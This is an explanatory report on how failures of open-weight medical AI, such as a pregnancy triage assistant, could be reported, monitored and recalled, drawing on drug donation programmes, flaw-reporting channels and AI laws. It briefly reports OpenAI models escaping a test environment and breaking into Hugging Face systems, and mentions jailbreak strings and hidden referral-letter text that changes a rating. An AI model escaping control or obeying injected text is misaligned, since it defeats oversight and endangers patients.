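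Each country has to apply for its tablets, so the programme can withhold them. In 2025, it suspended approvals for 234 districts and similar areas in six countries, covering 64 million treatments, until surveys showed whether people there still needed the drug. The suspensions were unrelated to safety, but the programme could also suspend approvals after a cluster of comas. Supply also depends on the other funders. Angola and Mozambique suspended their applications for lack of money in 2025, when American aid cuts affected 32 of the programme's partner countries.

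Villagers can stop treatment too. In one project in south-western Cameroon, 27.7% of eligible people refused ivermectin, and an evaluation linked the refusals to poor communication and doubt about the drug. A ministry that hid the triage fault might similarly lose its midwives' trust once they heard about it.

### Bedaquiline and active monitoring

Bedaquiline treats tuberculosis that resists the standard drugs. The FDA approved it in December 2012 on limited evidence. In one trial, ten of the 79 patients on bedaquiline died, compared with two of the 81 on a placebo. The drug can also disturb the heart's rhythm. Its maker, Janssen, and the American aid agency USAID began a donation programme in 2015, initially for 30,000 courses of treatment. Countries ordered the drug through the Global Drug Facility, an international supplier of tuberculosis medicines.

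Because those deaths were unexplained, waiting for doctors to volunteer reports would have been reckless. In the same year WHO introduced active drug-safety monitoring, in which clinics examine every patient on a new tuberculosis drug at set times. *Clinical standards for the management of adverse effects during treatment for TB* lists the checks, which depend on the drugs and include heart traces and tests of blood, hearing and eyesight. Depending on its budget, a programme can record only serious events or all of them. Because countries follow agreed methods, they can combine their results.

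Clinicians report what they find to the tuberculosis programme, and preferably to the national regulator too, by the deadline their country sets. Someone then has to decide whether the drug caused the harm. *Adverse drug reactions in South African patients receiving bedaquiline-containing tuberculosis treatment* describes how a panel from several medical disciplines did this in the Western Cape for reports from March 2015 to June 2016. When a patient had died, the panel also judged how much the drug had contributed. A ministry could use a similar panel to decide whether a midwife's mistake, the tool's rating or a missing ambulance contributed most to a death.

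Programmes for drug-resistant tuberculosis can check every patient because they treat few people. Tanzania enrolled 409 people for treatment in 2018, according to *Facilitators and barriers in implementation of active TB drug safety monitoring*. The triage assistant would handle that many consultations in about 20 minutes, at 10,000 a day. Tuberculosis patients also return to the clinic for months, whereas a woman whose case the tool rates as routine may not come back. The ministry could follow up only a sample of women, or those who reported a danger sign.

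The FDA, bedaquiline's home regulator, also received reports about the drug from abroad. *Real World Side Effect Profile of Bedaquiline* (Ahmad, 2026) found 3,499 reports in the FDA's database by the end of April 2025, 93.6% of them from outside the United States. A company that sells a drug in America must tell the FDA about serious unexpected reactions abroad as well as at home. This duty comes from the drug's approval, so it did not lapse when the donation programme ended in 2019. A developer that publishes weights has no such approval and no such duty, unless a regulator treats it as the manufacturer.

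Later evidence mostly favoured bedaquiline. A large study of South African patient records found that people who took it were less likely to die than those on older treatments. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the gap. WHO nevertheless moved bedaquiline into its preferred group of drugs in 2018. *Bedaquiline-containing regimens in patients with pulmonary multidrug-resistant tuberculosis in China* also concluded that the regimens were relatively safe and that active monitoring was feasible. If the clinics had only waited for complaints, the ten deaths in the early trial might have kept a useful drug from patients for longer.

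### COVAX, indemnities and compensation

COVAX, the international scheme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, delivered nearly two billion doses between 2021 and 2023, many of them donated. The manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over products they had developed in under a year, so a government usually had to sign an indemnity before it received any vaccine.

WHO and its partners set up a compensation programme for 92 lower-income economies alongside the indemnities. If a COVAX vaccine killed or permanently impaired someone, that person or their family could apply without proving that anyone was at fault. Independent reviewers examined the medical evidence, and the payment depended partly on the country's income per person. Donors financed the fund through a small charge on each dose. Claimants who accepted payment gave up further claims over the injury.

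Google's terms for MedGemma contain a similar indemnity but no fund, so a mother harmed by the triage assistant still has to find someone to sue. A fund would also encourage families to report harm, which hospital bills discouraged in Cameroon. Proving the cause would be difficult, though, because a clinic can record when a woman was vaccinated, but showing that a wrong rating led to her seizure requires the log and a judgement about what the midwife would otherwise have done.

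Indemnities also kept vaccines from some people. COVAX reserved doses for refugees and others whom governments could not reach, but few of those doses were delivered because some manufacturers refused to supply them without an indemnity and aid organisations could not take on the legal risk. A charity that wanted to run MedGemma in a refugee camp would face a similar problem with the unlimited indemnity Google requires.

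Health workers reported suspected reactions to the national immunisation programme or the regulator, and WHO advised countries to begin investigating serious cases within about two days. A national committee then judged whether the vaccine was responsible. The vaccine makers did not run the surveillance in the clinics.

The most important warning about AstraZeneca's vaccine came from Europe. In March 2021, several countries there suspended it after a few recipients developed rare blood clots, and the EU's medicines regulator confirmed a possible link in April. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which had just received 1.7 million doses through COVAX, postponed the vaccine's launch and later gave up most of the doses to other countries. That may have been too cautious, since COVID-19 was much more dangerous than the vaccine for most adults. But Congolese officials could act on the European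 reports because they had received the same vaccine.

### What the programmes have in common

| | Ivermectin | Bedaquiline | COVAX vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices harm | Family or village volunteer | Clinician at a scheduled check | Patient or health worker |
| Who receives the report | Donation programme and national pharmacovigilance system | Tuberculosis programme and regulator | Immunisation programme or regulator |
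| How fast | Promptly, with a yearly check | Each country sets a deadline | Investigation to begin within about two days |
| Who advises or judges | Mectizan Expert Committee | Expert panel, as in the Western Cape | National committee |
| Who pays | Merck for tablets; governments and aid for much of the fieldwork | Janssen for donated courses; governments and aid for clinics | Donors and governments; a fund for compensation |
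| Who can stop supply | Donation programme, Merck or the government | Janssen, the supplier or the government | Manufacturer, COVAX or the government |

In all of these programmes, a health worker can find out whom to tell and which form to use, and experts outside the sales department interpret the reports. The ministry could copy both arrangements cheaply. It would need a named person at the developer or integrator, a form with fields for the language and version, and a committee that includes a midwife.

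Donors have some leverage because they can withhold supply, but its effect on reporting is uncertain. The Mectizan programme could withhold supply from the beginning, and many projects still recorded nothing. A yearly application requires someone to answer a question about harm, but the answer can be no more accurate than the information from the villages.

### How weights differ from tablets

A tablet travels from Merck's factory in the Netherlands to a village in Togo unaltered, but the triage assistant has been fine-tuned and compressed, and its prompt may have changed last week. If two countries report missed danger signs from different derivatives of the same model, the cause may be the shared weights or two unrelated mistakes. Pooling reports internationally therefore works for faults in the base model but much less well for faults that an integrator has introduced.

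Numbered batches are easier to imitate. The ministry could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, like those that protect ClinGuard's log, alongside the prompt's version number, and show a short code for the pair on the screen. A midwife could then copy the code into her report, as a nurse copies a batch number from a vaccine vial.

The clearest difference between donated tablets and open weights is that tablets must be resupplied. Merck can ask about side effects before it sends next year's tablets, but 400 clinics could run the same weights for ten years without asking the developer for anything. Leverage would have to come from something else the ministry needs regularly, such as a funder's yearly payment for phones and staff. The funder could require an incident report before each payment. If it stopped paying, however, the clinics might keep using the tool without the staff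 who monitor it.

Copying also makes it hard to know who needs a warning. The Mectizan programme approves supplies for named countries, and a nurse can collect spare tablets from a village. But a clinic can give a neighbouring charity a copy of the assistant in a few minutes. A contact at the ministry doesn't help the charity's patients unless somebody knows the charity has the file. Developers could invite users to register for warnings, but the users who most need one may be those who got the file from a friend.

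The lesson of Loa loa applies to open-weight models better than any rule about supply does. Ivermectin is safe in most places but was dangerous where people also carried the Loa loa parasite, and the worldwide average concealed this. The triage assistant has a similar weakness in one language. The ministry could require it to pass the 59 danger-sign cases before launching it in the 80 clinics that use that language. If it failed, the other 320 clinics could still use it, just as most of the people tested in Okola could still take ivermectin.

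Ivermectin kills many of the Loa larvae, so anyone who gets through the first dose is much safer the next year. A midwife's hundredth consultation with the assistant, by contrast, is as risky as her first, and the risk may rise after an update. The ministry would therefore need to repeat its tests for as long as it used the tool.

### The case against the comparison

Critics of the comparison could argue that the integrator or the ministry is in Merck's position, as device law usually implies, rather than the developer that publishes the weights. Merck supplies a finished medicine with an approved use, while the developer supplies something closer to an ingredient and may not know that a clinic has it. Nobody expects someone who writes a chemistry textbook to monitor patients who take a drug made with its help. Critics could also argue that the word "donation" encourages a ministry to wait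 for warnings that no one has agreed to send.

Merck is also an unusual donor. It has supported one drug for nearly 40 years, while Google released MedGemma 1.5 and MedGemma 2 within a year. A developer has little commercial reason to keep investigating a model it has replaced. If governments demanded a Merck-style programme for every set of weights, small developers might stop publishing them, and clinics that can't afford a hosted service would lose the most.

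This argument is largely right for public downloads. A company can't run a reporting system for recipients it doesn't know, so a ministry that downloads Gemma 4 should assume that monitoring is its own job. The argument is weaker when a developer formally gives weights to a government, or when the developer's engineers help build the tool. The developer then knows the recipient and the purpose. It can agree to receive and investigate reports under a safety agreement, which is a written contract about who handles safety information.

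A local fault does not excuse a donor either. In Okola the danger came from a local parasite and not from any defect in Merck's tablets, but the donation programme still helped set up the surveillance that brought patients to hospital sooner.

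## Where failures of open models can be reported now

Suppose three people come across the triage fault in the same month. A midwife sees the assistant rate a woman with a severe headache as routine. An engineer at the ministry runs the 59 danger-sign cases, and the assistant fails three. A researcher abroad, who has never heard of the assistant, gets similar mistakes from the developer's original weights. Anyone who read all three reports would suspect that the fault came from the base model and want to warn everyone who uses that model.

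The reports would probably go to different places, though. The main channels, apart from the regulators of medicines and devices, are listed below. None of these channels legally obliges anyone to reply to a report of a wrong triage rating.

| Channel | Who may report | What counts | Who handles it | Do other users find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, normally with a news report | Harm or near harm involving AI | The database's editors | If they read the database |
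| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; it collects news stories | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it | The OECD | If they read the monitor |
| Model's page on Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Anything | The page's owner, if willing | If they revisit the page |
| Developer's own form | Usually anyone | Depends on the form | The developer | Seldom |
| CERT Coordination Center | Anyone | Security holes | The centre and the software's maker | Yes, if the centre publishes a notice |
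| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Any flaw or incident | The few organisations that accept its reports | Not automatically |

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm or nearly did, so the midwife's near miss would qualify. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that the AIID gathers incidents that have already appeared in the news. A journalist or the ministry would have to publish the midwife's case first. Few newspapers would print a story about a headache that a midwife handled correctly, and a story about a death would probably name the ministry's app rather than the weights inside it. The AIID is one of only three of the 12 systems that accept anonymous reports, which matters to a midwife who fears her employer.

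The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for AI incidents, so it would miss the same cases. The OECD has also designed a reporting framework with 29 fields, seven of them compulsory. There is no public form yet, but the Netherlands and some other countries use the framework to share information within government. A ministry could adopt it, but would still have to decide where to send the completed reports.

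*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AIID to study what happens after AI systems fail. The study started with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 onwards, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases. Software then searched the reports and other data on the remaining 480 incidents for evidence of the monitoring and reporting that three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act, call for.

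| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of monitoring after launch | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report, where the rule would apply | 82.9% |
| Internal monitoring detected the problem | 5.0% (24 incidents) |
| Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system | 57.5% |

These numbers don't show that companies broke the law, because news stories may omit monitoring that took place, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. The 5% is probably too low for failures in general, because a company that quietly finds and fixes a problem seldom makes the news.

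The paper also reports that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents met the Act's monitoring rule at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the others. That comparison is nearly circular, because the software judged whether monitoring existed partly by how the incident came to light. A more useful finding is that organisations often withdrew faulty systems, but usually after harm had occurred and outsiders had complained. The triage fault might never attract such complaints.

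### Model pages and developers' forms

The engineer could post the three failed cases on the model's page on Hugging Face, where each model has a public discussion area. The developer may answer, but doesn't have to. A warning there wouldn't appear on the pages of derivative models, which have their own owners and discussions. Many derivative pages name the base model, so a researcher could find them and post the warning on each, though MedGemma alone has about 1,000 derivatives.

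Google gets the email addresses of users who accept its terms for MedGemma on Hugging Face. It could therefore write to people who downloaded the original weights there, but not to a clinic that got a derivative from an integrator.

Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and even experienced researchers don't know which to use, according to Longpre and colleagues. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 lists separate addresses for problems with the model, risky output, security bugs and breaches of the policy. A wrong triage rating could belong under either of the first two. Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities deals mainly with attacks and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

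The reporting forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that Longpre and colleagues examined accept reports only about each company's own systems. A company could fairly reply that the triage assistant is the integrator's system. The engineer would have a better chance of getting a report accepted after reproducing the error with the original weights, but a midwife can't do that.

Sidhu and colleagues checked the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly mention a channel for reporting problems. The other five include Google DeepMind and Meta, which both release widely used open weights. Both companies have reporting forms elsewhere, but the omission suggests that outside reports aren't central to how they plan for safety.

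Developers may not pass on the reports that do reach them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish these reports or share them with competitors, even when other companies' models could have the same weakness.

### Security numbers and their limits

Software security has a much better way of telling users about flaws. When someone finds a security hole, an authorised body can give it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and publish a record of the affected versions. Organisations can then scan their computers for those versions.

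In 2024, for example, a security flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program that runs compressed language models, was listed as CVE-2024-34359. A malicious model file could make the computer run an attacker's commands, and version 0.2.72 fixed this. Without contacting the program's developers, an engineer could learn from the CVE record whether the ministry's servers were at risk.

The triage fault wouldn't normally get a CVE number, because it doesn't give an attacker a way in. The CVE system also relies on each version of a program either having a vulnerability or not, whereas the assistant rates 19 out of 20 danger signs correctly. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE records related to machine learning, which presumably leaves out bugs in ordinary software such as llama-cpp-python.

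The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which relays reports of security flaws between the people who find them and the software's makers, has the same limit. The researcher could report to it that hidden text in a referral letter changes the assistant's rating, but not that the assistant gives the wrong answer to an honest description of a headache.

### Proposals for reporting other flaws

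In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed an equivalent system for errors that aren't security holes, with a public register of flaws modelled on CVE. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, so what counts as a flaw depends heavily on what the developer has written down. If the documentation promises nothing about the local language, the developer could say that the triage fault isn't a flaw in the base model. It would still be a flaw in the assistant, which the ministry intended for women who speak that language.

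*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how failure reports could spread. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, might subscribe to "Llama 3.3". A ministry could presumably subscribe to the same tag and hear about a fault a researcher found on another continent, but it would have to know which base model its contractor had used.

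FLARE-AI, the online form that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, comes closest to putting this into practice. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory, and produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. A reporter can fill it in once and choose several recipients. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* lists model-hosting platforms, developers, government agencies and incident databases among the recipients.

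All three people in the example could use FLARE-AI, but it is at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The flaws that matter most for derivative models are those that spread through fine-tuning, and the team has left these to future work. The 49 experts the team consulted came mainly from North America and Europe.

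Another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would let organisations report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially. An industry alliance that includes Nvidia and Hugging Face published a draft in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The draft covers cybersecurity and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, so it probably wouldn't cover a wrong triage rating.

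### Whether users have ever had a warning

It is hard to find a case in which someone reported a clinical error in an open model and the developer then warned its users. The closest examples come from other fields.

At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, hundreds of people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They received a description of what the model was for and had to show statistically that its behaviour didn't match. An independent panel settled disputes. The institute paid for accepted reports and changed the model's documentation. This shows that a developer can handle reports about a model's behaviour as well as reports about its security. But a clinic that already has the weights on its phones has little reason to check the documentation again, so the changes may not reach it.

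In 2023, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that certain strings of text made both open and hosted chatbots ignore their safety training. Before publishing, the team told the companies that hosted the closed models, which could block the strings on their own servers, but nobody could block them in copies of open models on other people's computers.

One dataset publisher did warn its users. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators, contained links to child abuse images. LAION, the German non-profit that published it, took it offline. Eight months later, it released a cleaned version and urged organisations with the old one to switch. It made the warning public because, like a developer of open weights, it had no full list of who held a copy.

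### What the reporting laws cover

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has 10 days to report a death, two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other cases. Near misses don't count, so the provider wouldn't have to report a wrong rating that the midwife caught.

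The rule still doesn't apply if a woman in Uganda dies after a wrong rating. It covers systems on the EU market and requires the provider to report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. For a death in Uganda there is no such authority, even if the integrator sells the same assistant in Spain. If the death revealed a defect in the Spanish version, the integrator would have to correct it, but someone would first have to tell the integrator.

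Even a death in Spain might not lead to a report under the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rule. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves harm to health from AI medical devices to device law, and providers of these devices have to report only violations of fundamental rights under the rule. The rule also has little to apply to before December 2027 because of the later start dates for high-risk systems.

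The Act has a separate reporting duty for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each word fragment. A model with four billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ calculations,

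or about one-fortieth of the threshold. Models small enough for a clinic's phone will usually be exempt.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act's reporting duty covered this case but may not cover future ones. In October, Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic by late November. OpenAI was running the models itself when they escaped, but a developer whose weights run in someone else's clinic would have much less to report.

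California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is even further from the triage fault. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
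- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, but the midwife's case wouldn't qualify. An integrator's fine-tuning alters the weights, but the licence allows it. Under California's definition, which New York has adopted, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. The assistant understates about 250 danger signs a year, so it could in time harm more than 50 women, but in separate incidents.

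### HealthAI's early-warning system

HealthAI, a non-profit based in Geneva, is building a channel that would suit the ministry better. It says its Global Regulatory Network had ten members by July 2026: the United Kingdom, Singapore, India, Zambia, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia, Peru, the Philippines and Portugal. Members get training and an assessment of how well they regulate health AI. They also agree to share data through a Global Early Warning System, so that countries can be alerted to harmful events elsewhere in the network. The UK's regulator, the MHRA, joined first and said it would share early warnings with other regulators.

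HealthAI's warning system is not yet running, although the organization's website describes it in the present tense, which could lead a ministry to think otherwise. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* schedules construction for 2026 and the start of testing for the first quarter of 2027, so the system has presumably received no reports of harm so far. HealthAI (2026) scheduled the trial launch of a related tool, a public directory of registered health AI products, for its London forum in November 2026.

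HealthAI hasn't said in its published descriptions whether a warning will name the base model. It may not, because the warning system builds on the technical foundations of the directory, which lists registered products. Base models aren't normally registered, and a tool that a ministry built for its own clinics may not be either. If Zambia, India and Peru each reported a different app, the product names wouldn't show that all three used the same weights. HealthAI could still solve this by adding a compulsory field for the base model before testing begins.

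The network also doesn't include Uganda or Kenya, where health services have tried or used open models, or the United States, where Google and Meta are based. Rwanda had agreed to join in early 2026 but wasn't among the ten members in July. Because the members are governments and regulators, a midwife's report would have to pass through her own country's system first. HealthAI had 18 staff in 2025, so it will depend on those national systems to investigate.

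### What a useful report contains

People reporting failures want short forms, but investigators want detail. Longpre and colleagues compared several reporting systems, in which one of OpenAI's forms has seven fields and the form from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. To identify the model, most forms ask only for its name. Developers said they also needed to know which version was used, through which product, and where.

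A report on a tool built from open weights should also name the base model. The report template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has fields for the model's name and version, but no separate field for the base model and none for language. Language is also missing from the roughly 30 kinds of information in Longpre and colleagues' comparison.

For the triage fault, a useful report could look like this.

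| Field | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, model name, size and release | The app, automatically |
| Derivative version | Fine-tuning version 3, 4-bit compression, prompt version 14 | The app, automatically |
| Language | The language and dialect of the consultation | Midwife |
| Setting | Country, rural clinic, offline phone, midwife as user | Ministry's records |
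| Input and output | Invented woman, 36 weeks pregnant, with severe headache and blurred vision; rated routine | Engineer, from the midwife's account |
| Correct answer | Urgent, with the guideline that says so | Clinician |
| Frequency | 3 of 59 danger-sign cases | Engineer |
| Consequence | Near miss; the midwife referred the woman anyway | Midwife |
| Already informed | Integrator and regulator | Engineer |

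The midwife would only have to give the language, what happened and what she did about it, plus the version code if the app can't fill it in. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest letting people mark answers, such as dates and the number of people affected, as known, estimated or unknown, and send follow-up reports. That would let her send the first report on the day of the incident.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. A language model can give a bad answer once and a good one the next time, so a developer that tried the midwife's case once and got the right answer might otherwise close the report.

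The engineer can also find out who needs the report most by running the same cases on the original weights, the fine-tuned version before compression, and the compressed file used in the clinics. If the compressed file fails five cases out of 100 and the other two versions fail one each, the difference could well be chance. If it fails 20 out of 400 and the others fail four each, compression almost certainly caused the extra failures, and the integrator can fix it. But if the original weights also fail 20, the developer needs the report, and so does everyone else who has built a triage tool on them.

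## How copied weights can be updated or recalled

Suppose the engineer's tests show that compression caused the triage fault. The integrator can make a better file within a week, but the faulty one stays on each phone until someone replaces it. If the fault were in the original weights, the developer would have the same problem with far more copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall every copy of a published model, and that its developer can't guarantee users will adopt a fix.

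### Updates, corrections and removals

The integrator can offer a new version and let clinics decide whether to install it. It can correct the fault by replacing the file or changing a setting on phones already in use. Or it can remove the assistant from use.

Device law treats both correction and removal as recalls, so a product can be recalled without being sent back to the factory. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the American definition, which covers removing or correcting a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. Under the FDA's guidance, a correction can be a repair, a new label or patient monitoring. Replacing the compressed file because it understates danger signs would therefore probably be a recall, even if the integrator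 called it "version 4". A new version that only answers faster would be an ordinary update.

American manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily, but they must report corrections and removals made to reduce a health risk. AHRMM (2021), an association of hospital supply managers, explains that the FDA can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to recall a dangerous device.

| What a recall needs | Infusion pump | Triage assistant on offline phones |
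|---|---|---|
| Identification | Serial number on the case | Version code, if the app shows one |
| List of holders | Sales records | Ministry's list of phones, without any copies that staff passed on |
| Notice | Letter to the hospital | Call or text message to the clinic |
| Authority to act | Manufacturer, or the regulator by order | Whoever controls the phones |
| Substitute | Another pump | Paper checklist, older version or a nurse on the phone |
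| Proof of completion | Returned pump or signed form | New version code from every phone |

Proving that an update or recall is complete takes evidence that recipients acted on the notice, as well as evidence that they received it. The American rules, which Chan Robles reproduces, call for checks on both.

### Moving to a new base model

A company that hosts a model can change it without telling anyone. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine such companies and found none that lets an outsider verify that the running model is the one described in its safety report. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months.

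A copy of the weights that passed the ministry's tests in January is the same file in December, and the ministry can test a replacement before installing it. This is an advantage for a health service with few engineers.

Replacing the base model also means checking the small correction, BA, that the integrator trained to fit the original table of weights, W. If the new base has a different table, W′, then W′ + BA is a model that nobody has trained or tested. The correction won't load if the tables differ in size, which the engineer will notice at once, but if they are the same size, it may load without warning and work badly.

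The integrator normally has to repeat the fine-tuning and compression, check the prompt and run all the tests again. At five minutes each, the 300 danger-sign cases needed per language would take a clinician 25 hours, or 150 hours for six languages.

The total score can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version fails 15 of the 300 cases and the new one fails nine, including four that the old version got right. A clinician should read those four before anyone installs the update, because they may all involve the same symptom.

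González and colleagues explain that, until recently, updating an AI device in the United States or the EU required a new approval, which was slow and expensive. Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe its planned changes and tests in advance, then make those changes without returning for approval. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Such a plan could cover retraining on new cases, but not a new intended purpose or a change that introduces new risks. An integrator would find it harder to write a plan for the next version of MedGemma, because it can't know what Google will change.

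### How updates changed tuberculosis screening

The best measurements of what an update can do come from software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The software scores each image, and the screening programme sets the score above which a person gets a laboratory test. These are commercial products rather than open language models, but health services use them in similar places, often where there is no radiologist.

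*CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa, 99 of whom had laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. The middle columns below show what happens if a programme keeps its threshold at 40.

| Version | Tuberculosis cases caught | People sent for a laboratory test | Threshold that best matches a radiologist |
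|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.8% | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 88.9% | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 66.7% | 10.3% | 20 |

Version 7 was about as good as the others at telling sick people from healthy ones, but it gave lower scores. A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would therefore have gone from missing one case in nine to one in three. With the threshold at 20, version 7 caught 79.8% of cases.

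A rival product's scores rose instead. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. To hold detection at 90% of cases with the new version, the programme would have had to raise its threshold from 0.217 to 0.480. Keeping the old threshold would have sent 570 more people for laboratory tests and found 17 more cases. That may be worth it for a programme with spare tests, but it could overwhelm a small laboratory.

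In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used 12,890 images from Dhaka and found that the threshold for catching 90% of tuberculosis cases moved only from 61 to 60 between two versions of qXR, but fell from 62 to 50 for CAD4TB. A programme therefore can't assume that an update will be harmless, or guess whether it will lead to more missed patients or more tests.

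The effect of an update may also depend on local equipment. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared five X-ray systems in South Africa and Lesotho. The threshold for catching 90% of cases was between 51 and 54 on all five systems with version 6 of CAD4TB, but ranged from 7 to 39 with version 7. The range is rough because one of the five groups included only 17 people with tuberculosis, but a single national threshold may no longer be suitable after such an update.

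Studies also differ on how much more accurate version 7 is than version 6. Qin and colleagues found a significant improvement, as did Nzimande and colleagues, but Fehr and colleagues did not. A ministry shouldn't rely on results from another country or from the manufacturer.

WHO tells programmes to set the threshold separately for each product, setting and population. Repeating this for every release is a lot of work, and Nzimande and colleagues write that there is no straightforward protocol for it. According to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, there is little data on the best threshold for people without symptoms. People without symptoms made up nearly half of the tuberculosis cases in the Vietnamese test.

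Manufacturers have made the work harder by not explaining what they changed. Codlin and colleagues note that programmes had to discover for themselves which changes affected accuracy. In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks manufacturers seeking its approval for a version history and an explanation of why evidence from an older version still applies. WHO's advice also fell behind. WHO endorsed this kind of software in 2021 after assessing three products, and new versions of all three came out before it approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

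The triage assistant doesn't show the midwife a score, but an update could still make it more or less likely to choose "urgent". Running the old and updated versions on the ministry's fixed set of danger-sign cases would show any such change. The test would take fairly little computing power because the cases are short texts rather than X-rays.

### Bugs, security fixes and the end of support

Developers don't fix every model. Google corrected a bug in one four-billion-parameter version of MedGemma but had no plans to update a closely related one, because it hadn't noticed a significant loss of performance, according to its *Bug fix in MedGemma 4B-IT*. When MedGemma 1.5 came out, Golden and Mahvar told developers who needed the larger 27-billion-parameter model to keep using version 1. Both decisions may be sensible, but a ministry should know whether the developer is still improving the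 model it uses.

Security fixes often change the program that runs the weights rather than the weights themselves. Fixing the flaw in llama-cpp-python, for example, required only a new version of the program. A ministry should install such a fix quickly, but the new version might prepare text for the model slightly differently. Running the 59 danger-sign cases first would take about five hours, a reasonable delay unless attackers are already using the flaw.

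A weakness in the weights is harder to fix. If hidden text in a referral letter can change the assistant's rating, the integrator has to retrain the model or add a filter to the app. Every model derived from the same base model may need the same work.

When a company retires a hosted model, its customers have to move to another one, but copied weights keep running after the developer has stopped looking for faults, so a ministry may not notice that support has ended. The ministry should keep the original weights, the fine-tuning examples and the conversion software. Without them, it may not be able to rebuild the assistant if the integrator goes out of business.

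### How often AI devices are recalled

About one in 20 AI devices on the American market has been recalled. Ren and colleagues put the share at 4.8%. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 60 recalled devices among 950 (6.3%), and 182 recalls in total because some devices were recalled more than once.

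| Cause of recall, from Lee and colleagues | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

Software is a common cause of recalls, but its share depends on who classifies the causes. Chen and colleagues studied 162 recalls using the root causes listed in FDA data, and those causes come mostly from the manufacturers. Software accounted for 46% of the recalls, mostly through faulty design, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75.2% of 113 recalls to software problems, including scans that went missing or went to several patients.

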